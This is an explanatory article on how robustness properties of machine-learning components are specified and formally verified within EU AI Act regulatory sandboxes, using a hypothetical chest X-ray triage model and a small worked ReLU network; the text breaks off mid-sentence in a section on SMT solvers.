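# Robustness Validation and Formal Verification of Machine-Learning Components in Regulatory Sandboxes

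## What a regulatory sandbox is and what its results are worth in law

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test a new product for a limited time under a public authority's supervision, normally before the product reaches the market. The authority learns how the technology behaves, and the company learns how the law applies to it while the product is still easy to change. Consumers should also benefit from safer products, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

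The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, obliges every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence. Much of the work in such a sandbox is legal advice, but some of it can be engineering. For example, a developer may want to show that a trained model still gives acceptable outputs when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile. Engineers can attempt this by mathematical proof, statistical testing or deliberate attack on the model, and these methods support very different claims. The EU rules determine how such claims are treated after the sandbox ends.

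### The component and the two ways of checking it

A machine-learning component is a trained model together with the fixed processing of its inputs and outputs, and it forms one part of a larger system. In a hypothetical hospital product that sorts chest X-rays, software first shrinks each image to a standard size. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer has tuned on example images, then turns the image into a score between 0 and 1. A last step marks the image as urgent if the score is above 0.7. These three steps make up the component. The X-ray machine, the worklist that shows the mark and the radiologist who reads it belong to the surrounding system. Nobody wrote down what an urgent X-ray looks like, so a reviewer has no such rules to read when checking the component.

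Verification means checking that the component satisfies a stated property. For the X-ray sorter, the property might be that no change of up to 2% in pixel brightness removes the urgent mark from any of 500 chosen images that carry one. Validation means checking that the component does what its intended use requires, in the conditions of that use. For the sorter, this means checking that it picks out the patients who need quick attention, with this hospital's machines and mix of illnesses.

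Success at one is no guarantee of success at the other. A sorter that marks every image as urgent satisfies the brightness property perfectly and is useless. A sorter that serves the radiologists well for a month may still lose the mark on one of the 500 images when the brightness shifts by 1%, simply because no such image turned up that month. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" more narrowly, for the data they hold back to tune a model. The AI Act has that usage as well, where it deals with training, validation and testing data sets.)

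### From application to exit report

Article 57 of the AI Act sets the framework for sandboxes, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57* reproduces it as amended in 2026. The European Commission added common rules for all AI sandboxes in the Union in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, adopted on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, contains the regulation's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain an EU act's purpose and guide its interpretation. Many working details come from the Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). The Commission rewrote parts of that draft before adoption, including the recitals on fees and outside assessors, so its details carry less weight than the final recitals or Article 57.

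The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", first applies to the competent authority, the public body that runs the sandbox. Under the draft, a project qualified if its AI system was not yet on the market or was due for substantial modification. A Greek press report on the final regulation, newmoney's *ΕΕ*, gives much the same condition. The authority then considers why the firm needs a sandbox, what regulators could learn from the project, and how mature, novel and publicly useful it is. The draft gave the authority three months to answer. The final recitals include a lack of testing environments among the practical difficulties that favour admission. Small and medium-sized firms have priority and pay nothing unless exceptional costs arise.

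The provider and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan, which the law defines as a document describing the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. The draft also called for an end date, a list of the legal duties within the project's scope, and safeguards with a procedure for serious incidents. The plan is the document that matters most to an engineer because it determines what evidence the sandbox can produce. The sandbox can produce evidence about the X-ray sorter's robustness if the plan names robustness as a topic, along with a property and a method of checking it, but not if the plan deals only with the lawful use of patient data. The draft allowed for both kinds of plan, since it tied a project's length partly to how much of the later legal assessment the project would cover. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wanted authorities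 to consider objectives and scope even earlier, as a criterion for admitting a project.

The supervised work then takes place in the sandbox, which can be a physical site, a digital environment or a mix of the two, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an introduction by Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. The regulator and two other public bodies rehearsed the procedure on two start-up cases between May 2025 and March 2026. One result was a roadmap for combining the AI Act with medical-device law, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026).

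An authority does not need its own laboratory. The final recitals encourage it to provide test infrastructure or refer firms to it, and to work with bodies such as the Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities. Firms can also test in real-world conditions if the sandbox plan includes the plan for those tests. Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that is identified must be mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the firm's participation. The firm remains liable for any damage to third parties, but it does not face administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

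When a project ends, the authority provides an exit report detailing the activities, their results and the lessons learned. On request, it also issues a written proof of the activities "successfully carried out" in the sandbox. "Successfully" seems to describe the activities and not the product, so a provider could receive the proof for a test campaign that ran as agreed but found forty failures. A later reader therefore needs the exit report to learn how the component performed. That report can be published only if both the provider and the authority explicitly agree, and the Commission also needs the provider's agreement to read it.

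### The duty behind the tests, and its dates

Most robustness tests in an EU sandbox would help show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. It requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity includes resistance to outsiders' attempts to alter the system's behaviour, such as inputs crafted to make a model err.

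Article 15 contains no figures. The provider has to propose and defend answers to questions such as whether a 2% change in brightness is the right one to consider, and how many lost marks in 10,000 images a hospital should tolerate.

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment. The X-ray sorter would normally be high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device.

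*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| What begins | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has at least one national AI sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 15 and related duties apply to high-risk uses under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
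| The same duties apply to high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Member states may set up a sandbox jointly or join an existing one, as long as national coverage is equivalent. The Commission's AI Office may also run one at Union level for the limited group of systems it supervises directly.

A national sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will therefore have four months before the duties apply to Annex III systems and a year before they apply to products under Annex I. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Early projects may well have to agree with the authority on what "robust" means for their component, and their exit reports will then go to assessors who took no part in those discussions.

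A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Omnibus has no equivalent rule for accuracy and robustness, although the Commission is to limit particular duties for some products under Annex I where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

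### What an exit report is worth

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, somebody must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements. For the X-ray sorter, this would normally involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products of a given kind. The body would check compliance with Article 15 as part of the procedure under medical-device law. The Union's codes for designating notified bodies cover only biometric systems from Annex III, and providers of the other systems in that annex assess their own conformity. The first outside body to examine one of those systems critically may be a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, and this may happen years later because something has gone wrong.

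Under Article 57(7), the provider may use the exit report and the written proof to demonstrate compliance, in the conformity assessment or in market surveillance. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents positively into account, with a view to speeding up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. An assessor who refuses to read the exit report therefore breaches this obligation.

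According to recital 20 of the Implementing Regulation, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to place the system on the market or put it into service, and it creates no presumption of conformity.

A provider that applies a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that an assessor presumes the product meets the requirement in question unless there is a reason to conclude otherwise. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request and the Union then lists in its Official Journal. Taking part in a sandbox does not create this presumption. The provider still has to show that the X-ray sorter is robust enough, and the exit report is one piece of evidence among others. The report also cannot replace the declaration of conformity, the signed statement in which a provider takes responsibility for compliance.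 Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* already drew that distinction when summarising the draft.

It is less clear what "positively" requires of an assessor. It can hardly mean accepting every result in the report, because that would amount to a presumption of conformity. It presumably rules out making a firm repeat a sound test for no reason. Article 57 has no special rule for a report that records many failures or relies on poor tests. Its stated aim is speed, and nothing in it lowers the requirements. The most sensible reading is probably that the assessor must consider the report fairly and then decide how much it proves.

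That decision is easier for someone who took part in the sandbox. Under Recital 18, authorities should involve notified bodies where appropriate, so that they learn early what the firm is doing and whether its tests match the state of the art. This creates a tension, because a body that helped to shape a test may later have to judge it. Under the same recital, involvement must not compromise the body's tasks or its compliance with its own legal requirements. Other readers will have had no part in the sandbox. The Implementing Regulation aims at mutual recognition of results across the Union, so an exit report from one country may be read in another. Under Recital 22, any published report should therefore be in an official language of the EU institutions, preferably one that many providers across borders understand. Even with a good translation, a reader abroad who finds the word "robust"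 still has to work out what the firm tested.

### Aircraft, cars and machinery

The AI sandbox is only partly open to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on civil aviation and motor vehicles. High-risk AI in these products falls mainly under the sector's own rules. The Union intends to add requirements like those of the AI Act to those rules over time, and under Article 2(2) of the Act as amended, the sandbox provisions apply to such systems only to the extent that it has already done so. Recital 21 of the Implementing Regulation repeats the limit for real-world tests. A firm with a neural network that helps to land an aircraft can therefore use an AI Act sandbox only to the extent that aviation law has incorporated the requirements for high-risk AI.

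The European Union added machinery to this group in the Omnibus by moving it from Section A to Section B. It also ordered the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements are in place, the maker of a factory robot whose camera stops the arm when a person comes near is in the same position as the aircraft firm.

The Omnibus also adds Article 60a, under which member states may let these firms test Section B products in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, expressly to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, including on robustness. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the firm must agree a testing plan with the authority. Unlike the sandbox rules, Article 60a does not provide for an exit report or require later assessors to take the results positively into account, even if the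 testing is identical to that in a sandbox.

### Sandboxes without such a statute

Many regulatory sandboxes, in Europe and elsewhere, operate without anything like Article 57(7). The Union is now trying to give sandboxes in general a common shape through a non-binding Council Recommendation, which the Commission proposed on 9 September 2026. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. Member states agreed on common principles in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These general sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements. An AI Act sandbox gives a firm guidance and protection from fines under Article 57, but it does not change the requirements for placing the firm's product on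 the market.

If no statute gives the final report legal status, its value depends on who reads it. The regulator that ran the sandbox may rely on its own findings, while another regulator may ignore them. Under the AI Act, the reader must at least consider the report. In both cases, the reason to believe the report's findings has to come from somewhere other than the law.

Suppose the exit report on the X-ray sorter records that the firm proved the brightness property for all 500 images, and that the sorter missed no urgent case among 10,000 others. A notified body reviewing the file a year later must take these results positively into account but may not treat them as conclusive. The proof covers only 500 images and one kind of change, while the hospital will use the sorter on new images. The test covers 10,000 cases, but the notified body did not see where they came from or how the firm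 chose them. The firm may also have retrained the network since. What makes a technical result good enough for a later assessor to rely on?

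## What a robustness or safety property says

Before relying on a technical result, an assessor has to know what the firm claimed. The claim "No change of up to 2% in pixel brightness removes the urgent mark" can be read in two ways. It may cover only uniform changes, where the whole X-ray becomes lighter or darker by up to 2%, as it might after a slightly different exposure. Or it may cover changes where each pixel varies independently by up to 2%, some becoming lighter and others darker. The second reading covers far more images, so a network that satisfies the first can still fail the second.

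### A condition on inputs and a condition on outputs

Engineers avoid this ambiguity by writing a property in two halves. The precondition picks out the inputs that the property is about, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output for each of them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification numbered 42119-3 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, puts the component between the two:

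{precondition on x} y = f(x) {postcondition on y}

Here f is the component, x an input and y the output. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A single counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, disproves the property. In the draft's example, the precondition covers images slightly darker or lighter than a reference picture of a dog, and the postcondition is that the output is still "dog".

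Local robustness has this form. Take one input x, a way of measuring the distance d between two inputs, and a limit ε (epsilon). For a classifier, which outputs one of a fixed set of labels, local robustness at x means:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

The inputs x′ within the limit make up the perturbation set. A regression model outputs a number, and a number usually moves a little when the input does, so the property needs a second limit δ (delta):

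for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

The X-ray sorter contains both kinds of model, because its network outputs a score and its last step marks images with scores above 0.7 as urgent. Suppose the score never moves by more than 0.05 within the perturbation set. An image with a score of 0.90 stays marked as urgent, since its score cannot fall below 0.85. An image with a score of 0.72 could drop to 0.67 and lose the mark.

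A safety property often has no reference input. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call a model's predictions safe if they violate none of the specifications given beforehand, and cite a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. One specification might be that the network never advises a hard turn when the other aircraft is more than 10 km away and receding. The precondition is a range of distances and directions, and the property covers every input in that range.

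### Global robustness, accuracy, generalisation and monotonicity

Local robustness covers the inputs close to one given input. The standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) gives the example of an image correctly classified as a car, which the network must still classify as a car after any rotation within 5 degrees. The result applies only to that image. A global property covers all possible inputs, and one might express global robustness by requiring the formula above to hold for every x in the domain, the set of inputs the network is meant for.

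A classifier that separates urgent X-rays from normal ones cannot keep the same label under every small change to every image. If an urgent X-ray fades by tiny steps into a normal one, the label must change somewhere between two almost identical images. A usable global property therefore limits how much the score can change, or allows the answer "unsure" near the boundary. According to the standard, global properties are easier to state when each input has its own meaning, as in collision avoidance, than when it is one pixel among thousands.

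Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the output is correct, so measuring it requires knowing the correct outputs. The formula for local robustness uses the model's own output on x instead of the correct one. Generalisation is how well a model's accuracy on its training examples carries over to new examples. A model can generalise very well to ordinary images and still change its answer when someone adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern.

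Monotonicity constrains the direction of a change but not its size. A model that estimates a car's braking distance should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed. A monotone model could still jump from 40 to 90 metres between 60 and 61 km/h. Another model's estimate might fall by a centimetre at a few points as speed rises, which breaks monotonicity but would satisfy any sensible δ.

Article 15 and standards writers both use "robustness" in a wider sense than any of these formulas captures. An ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), gives the example of a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of male and female speakers and then used where 80% are male. If it gets 95% of women's sentences and 85% of men's right, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though the recordings are undistorted.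 The draft counts this as a robustness concern, but no perturbation set around individual recordings would reveal it.

### The four property types of ISO/IEC 24029-2

The 2023 standard describes four types of property for neural networks, and states that the list is not exhaustive.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain. Local robustness of a classifier is a stability property. A firm can ask a closed question, such as whether the urgent mark stays under every brightness shift up to 2%, or an open one, such as how large the shift can get before the mark disappears. The open question gives a regulator more information, because an answer such as "stable up to 1.4%" is still useful if someone later decides that 2% was the wrong limit. ISO/IEC recommends stability for any decision-making by a neural network, but not for chaotic systems,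 where a small change in the input should sometimes produce a very different output.

Sensitivity is how much the output varies, usually with a threshold, and it suits regression. For the braking model, a sensitivity property might be that a 1 km/h error in the speed reading never changes the estimate by more than 2 metres. A note to the standard's definition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative, which seems reversed. The 2022 ISO/IEC draft described sensitivity as responding when the change is informative. A sandbox plan can avoid this confusion by giving the formula.

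Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. The standard's example is a check that the most important pixels for recognising a vehicle lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. For the X-ray sorter, they should lie on the lungs and not on the hospital's name in the corner. Of the four types, this one relies most on human judgement. The standard accepts that experts may disagree about whether a ranking of inputs is acceptable, and suggests a vote as one way to decide. The statistical draft adds that explanations can differ widely from one output to the next, so a few convincing pictures are weak evidence about the whole domain.

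A reachability property covers many steps in a row. Suppose a network controls a warehouse cart by reading the distance to a wall ten times a second and choosing a speed. The property could be that a cart starting 5 to 10 metres from the wall, at no more than 2 metres per second, never touches it. Limiting the error in each speed command does not guarantee this, because small errors can add up. The property needs a model of the environment, here the equations for how the cart moves and brakes, and the result holds only where those equations are accurate. If the environment includes chance, the property becomes a limit on the probability of reaching the wall.

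ISO and IEC published this standard in August 2023. Applying it would create a presumption of conformity only if it became a harmonised standard. Two related documents are still drafts. The statistical draft, which is to become Part 3 of the same series, dates from December 2025 and reached the end of its ballot stage on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry in Serbia's standards catalogue. The 42119-3 specification went back to its committee after a vote in October 2025. A second version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), entered formal approval on 6 February 2026, and the catalogues still list it as a draft. A firm that cites either draft should give the date of the version it used.

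### From a physical change to a set of inputs

A tool that checks a property needs the perturbation set expressed in numbers. Suppose the sorter's network receives a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The table gives five kinds of change in numerical form, where x_i is the original value of pixel i. Any value that would fall below 0 is set to 0, and any value that would rise above 1 is set to 1.

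| Change | Altered images in the set | Numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern of small changes | each pixel takes any value from x_i − ε to x_i + ε | 50,176 |
| Overall brightness | x_i + b, with the same b for all pixels | 1 |
| Blur | (1 − t)·x_i + t·B_i, where B is a strongly blurred copy and t runs from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | the image turned by an angle θ, for example from −5° to 5° | 1 |
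| Sensor noise | x_i + n_i, where each n_i is random | 50,176 |

The first row is a norm ball, which contains every image within a given distance of the original. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The norm in the table takes the largest change in any one pixel. Another common one, the Euclidean norm, takes the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Brightening the whole image by 0.02 has size 0.02 under the first norm and about 4.5 under the second. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 under both. Which change is bigger therefore depends on the norm, so a robustness claim is undefined if the report gives ε without it.

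A brightness range can come from measurements. Suppose exposure at the hospital varies by 10% either way, so the signal in every pixel is multiplied by some k between 0.9 and 1.1. If the machine's software takes the natural logarithm of the signal, multiplying by k becomes adding log k, which lies between −0.105 and 0.095. If black and white are five units apart on this logarithmic scale, every pixel shifts by between −0.021 and 0.019 of the full range. This shift of about 2% justifies the figure in the sorter's property, and a regulator can check each step.

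The plan also has to state where in the processing the change occurs. A property that covers 2% changes to the original X-ray differs from one that covers 2% changes after the software shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so independent changes to the original pixels partly cancel out, while a uniform shift stays the same.

Rotation is harder, since many tools accept only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The engineer can calculate the darkest and lightest values that each pixel takes at any angle in the range. These limits form a box that contains every rotated image. The box also contains many images that no rotation produces, because near a sharp edge the limits run from almost black to almost white, and the network may fail on one of those images. Cutting the 10-degree range into a thousand slices gives a much smaller box for each slice, and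 a proof for every box covers the whole range. Alternatively, the engineer can put the rotation formula in front of the network and treat the two as a single function whose only input is the angle.

A box is a poor way to describe random noise. If the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of values fall more than three standard deviations from zero. That is around 135 pixels in an image of 50,176, so a box of three standard deviations contains practically none of the images that the noise produces. Catching every pixel in 99% of images takes a box of about 5.2 standard deviations, and most of that larger box consists of patterns that would almost never occur by chance. For noise, it often makes more sense to state the probability that the label stays the same than to require the same label for every pattern in a box.

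For text, the set of inputs that a property covers can be quite different. The statistical draft describes tests that swap neighbouring letters in a sentence and check that the output stays the same. A sentence of 100 characters has at most 99 variants with one such swap, so a computer can try them all.

### When the formula and the requirement disagree

A precise property can still require the wrong behavior. Suppose a collapsed lung shows up on one X-ray only as a thin line, 1.5% brighter than its background. If every pixel may change independently by up to 2%, the perturbation set includes an image without the line. That image shows a healthy lung, but the property still requires the sorter to mark it urgent. A sorter that correctly clears the image fails the property, so any sorter that satisfies the property cannot be relying on the line.

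A better network would not remove this difficulty. The X-ray with the line and an otherwise identical one without it require different marks. If ε is 0.75% or more, the image halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets and would need both marks at once, so no function can satisfy both properties. A uniform brightness shift causes no such conflict here, because the line and its background brighten or darken together. ISO/IEC accordingly limits the stability criterion to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout.

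A model can also be robustly wrong. If the sorter gives an image of a collapsed lung a score of 0.1, and the score stays below 0.7 throughout the perturbation set, the sorter satisfies local robustness. To rule this out, the postcondition can require the correct label instead of the model's own answer. The result then depends on which images the firm counts. Suppose the sorter marks 460 of 500 urgent images correctly, and the firm proves that the mark survives every allowed change for 430 of them. The firm could truthfully report "robust on 93%" (430 of 460) or "correct and robust on 86%" (430 of 500), but only the second figure includes the 40 patients whom the sorter missed from the start.

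"Detect every pedestrian" is harder to formalize. Its precondition, "x shows a pedestrian", would need a formula that separates all possible camera images with a pedestrian from those without. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that the specifications of perception systems do not lend themselves to provable constraints.

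Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian with a formula can instead collect labelled images of pedestrians and state a property around each one. They can also train a second model to generate plausible images from a description, such as a pedestrian's position, and then prove a property for all positions in a range. Dolcetti and colleagues mention work of this kind, whose guarantees cover only the images that the second model can produce. A third option is to use a test set in place of a written requirement. The statistical draft distinguishes formal proof, which needs the expected behaviour written down in advance, from some statistical tests, which take it from the data. Properties are harder still to state for models that generate text or pictures, because somebody must first define when two outputs are similar enough to count as the same.

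### From robust in the set to robust in use

A firm that has proved local robustness for its images needs three further premises to conclude that the sorter will cope with real variation in the hospital, and the proof establishes none of them. The right answer must be the same throughout each perturbation set, the changes that occur in the hospital must lie inside those sets, and the sorter must treat future patients' images much as it treated the ones in the proof.

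Khlaaf and Ryan dispute two of these points. They regard the commonly used neighbourhoods as arbitrary, and they point out that nobody can list all future inputs. They doubt that such an analysis supports any useful claim about safety. They are literally right about future inputs, because two patients' X-rays differ by far more than 2% in most pixels, so the next patient's image will almost certainly lie outside all 500 sets. But a firm can still treat the 500 images as a sample. If it drew them at random from the hospital's urgent cases, the 86% estimates the share of future urgent images that the sorter will mark correctly and robustly. This estimate is statistical, although it is based on proofs about individual images, and it would be unreliable if the firm had picked easy images.

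The charge of arbitrariness is strongest against norm balls, because small ones miss some of the most ordinary changes that occur in practice. Rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels. Where a dark area meets a bright one, a pixel's value can change from nearly 0 to nearly 1, although a radiologist would hardly notice the difference. A ball measured by the largest pixel change would need an ε close to 1 to include the rotated image, and would then contain almost every possible image.

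Sets defined by physical parameters, such as exposure and angle, resolve much of this. Each member corresponds to something that could happen, and the hospital can measure the range. But the sets still depend on a formula for the physics, and a simple rotation of the image doesn't reproduce what happens when a patient turns slightly towards the detector, because ribs and organs then overlap differently. Changes also occur together, and the sorter may handle each one alone but fail on an image that is dark, tilted and blurred. The statistical draft therefore requires testing meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones.

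A proof over a physical set, such as a range of exposures and angles, does not cover tampering with the image file, because an attacker can alter pixels in any pattern. The norm ball is the better choice for this part of Article 15, although a real attacker need not stay within the 2% limit either. A firm that wants to show resistance to both accidents and attacks will probably need two properties with different perturbation sets.

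According to ISO/IEC, developers can choose the changes by breaking the intended conditions of use down into factors such as weather and lighting, or by collecting failures from the field to find changes that nobody had thought of. Supervised tests in a hospital allow the second approach before the product is on sale. If X-rays in the test logs are tilted by 8 degrees, a proof for tilts of up to 5 degrees does not cover them, and the firm has to widen the set of changes and prove the property again.

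## Proving a property for every input in a region

A perturbation set usually contains far more images than a computer could test. If each pixel of the X-ray takes one of 256 grey levels, a change of up to 2% allows about 11 levels per pixel, so an image of 50,176 pixels has 11^50,176 variants. If brightness can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many.

A verification tool calculates with the whole set of allowed inputs at once and produces a set that is certain to contain every resulting output. If every output in that set satisfies the property, the property holds for every allowed input. The calculated set is usually larger than the true set of outputs, and researchers in this field put much of their work into making it fit more closely without making the calculation too slow.

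A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged, so ReLU(−3) = 0 and ReLU(3) = 3. Many large networks also alternate weighted sums and ReLUs, with thousands or millions of units. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. The property is true because the highest value y reaches is 2, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The difficulty is proving this without trying every point.

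### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces each number with a range. The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. ReLU changes negative values to 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Because 4 is more than 2.5, this calculation does not prove the property.

The bound is correct, since no input makes y exceed 4, but it is higher than the true maximum because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and h2 only when x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units share the same x2. In a deep network such errors tend to grow from layer to layer, but the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

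Interval bounds are a basic form of abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that computer scientists use to check programs without running them. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) adapts this theory to neural networks. The engineer chooses a family of shapes, and the tool replaces each set of possible values with a shape that contains all of it. Intervals correspond to boxes. Zonotopes can also record that several values depend on the same variables. For example, if z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1, then z1 + z2 is 2·e1 and lies between −2 and 2. Intervals would give −4 to 4. Polyhedra, shapes with arbitrary flat sides, fit more closely still but take more computation.

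### Straight lines around a ReLU

The graph of a ReLU has a bend at zero, which makes it awkward to carry a formula through the network. A tool can get round this by enclosing the graph between straight lines. Suppose the number z that enters a ReLU can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The output h is 0 at z = l, stays at 0 until z = 0, and then rises to u at z = u. A straight line from one end of this graph to the other never falls below it, so

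h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, and the formula becomes h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Putting this into y = h1 + h2 gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. The two x2 terms cancelled, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound improves from 4 to 3 but is still above 2.5.

Engineers call this replacement a linear relaxation. Two widely used methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, rely on it. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as equivalent. In a deep network, the tool works backwards from the output, replacing units with straight lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

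If a unit enters the output with a negative weight, an upper bound on y needs a line below the unit's graph instead of above it. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects the bound. If the example had y = h1 − h2, α = 1 for h2 would give y ≤ 3, while α = 0 would give y ≤ 2, the true maximum. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a tool that adjusts these slopes automatically to get the best bound it can.

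Only units whose input can be either negative or positive need such lines. The tool can treat the other units exactly, because a unit whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, and a unit whose input is always negative outputs 0.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A tool can create more of these exact units by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, it might start with h1. If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which is at most 2, so this case is finished. If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly. With the straight line for h2, the bound in this case is

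y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

This can still be as high as 3, so the tool splits the case again on the sign of x1 − x2. It ends up with three cases:

| Case | h1 | h2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | at most 2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2·x1, hence 2 |

The cases cover every input, and y is at most 2 in each of them, so the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound because the tool calculates a bound for every case and splits only those whose bound is not good enough. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but three cases were enough here because the bound for x1 + x2 ≤ 0 was good enough whether h2 was on or off.

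Splitting the inputs also works. The range of x2 divides into four slices of width 0.5. In the slice from x2 = 0 to x2 = 0.5, h1 is at most 1.5 and h2 is at most 1, so intervals alone give y ≤ 2.5. The other three slices give the same bound, which is just enough for the proof. Halving the range of every input makes 32 boxes for five inputs but 2^50,176 boxes for an image with 50,176 pixels, so this approach suits networks with few inputs, and tools for images usually split on the ReLUs instead. The uniform brightness change is an exception, because only one number varies and the tool can slice its range as finely as necessary.

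### Holds, violated or unknown

If the limit in the example were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the property would be false, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2. Interval bounds would still give 4 and the linear relaxation 3. Neither bound proves a violation, because the excess over 1.9 could come entirely from the approximation, so both methods should answer "unknown". Branch and bound eventually reaches the case where both units are on and y is exactly 2·x1. The largest value there is 2, which an actual input attains, so the tool can answer "violated" and give that input as a counterexample.

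A sound verifier never returns "holds" when the property is false. Interval bounds, linear relaxation and branch and bound are all sound if computed correctly. A complete verifier also proves or disproves every property of the kind it accepts, given enough time. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can continue until every unit is exact, while a single round of interval bounds or linear relaxation is incomplete. In practice, every complete tool runs with a time limit and also returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit.

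The difference between "violated" and "unknown" matters in an exit report. In the previous section's example, the firm proved the property for 430 of the 460 urgent X-rays that the sorter marked correctly. The other 30 could be images with a known counterexample, which the firm has to fix or justify because more computing won't remove it. They could also be images on which the tool ran out of time, and a longer run might settle those.

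A tool can also give up soundness for speed. SobolBox, one of the entrants that Ladner and colleagues list, samples many inputs and searches near the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If none of these outputs violates the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. They may well be correct, but a regulator should not count them as proofs.

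### Handing the problem to a general solver

An engineer can describe the network as a list of constraints and use a general-purpose solver instead of writing a special tool. The engineer usually adds the opposite of the property, here y > 2.5, as another constraint. A solution to all the constraints is then a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines logical choices with arithmetic. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two statements:

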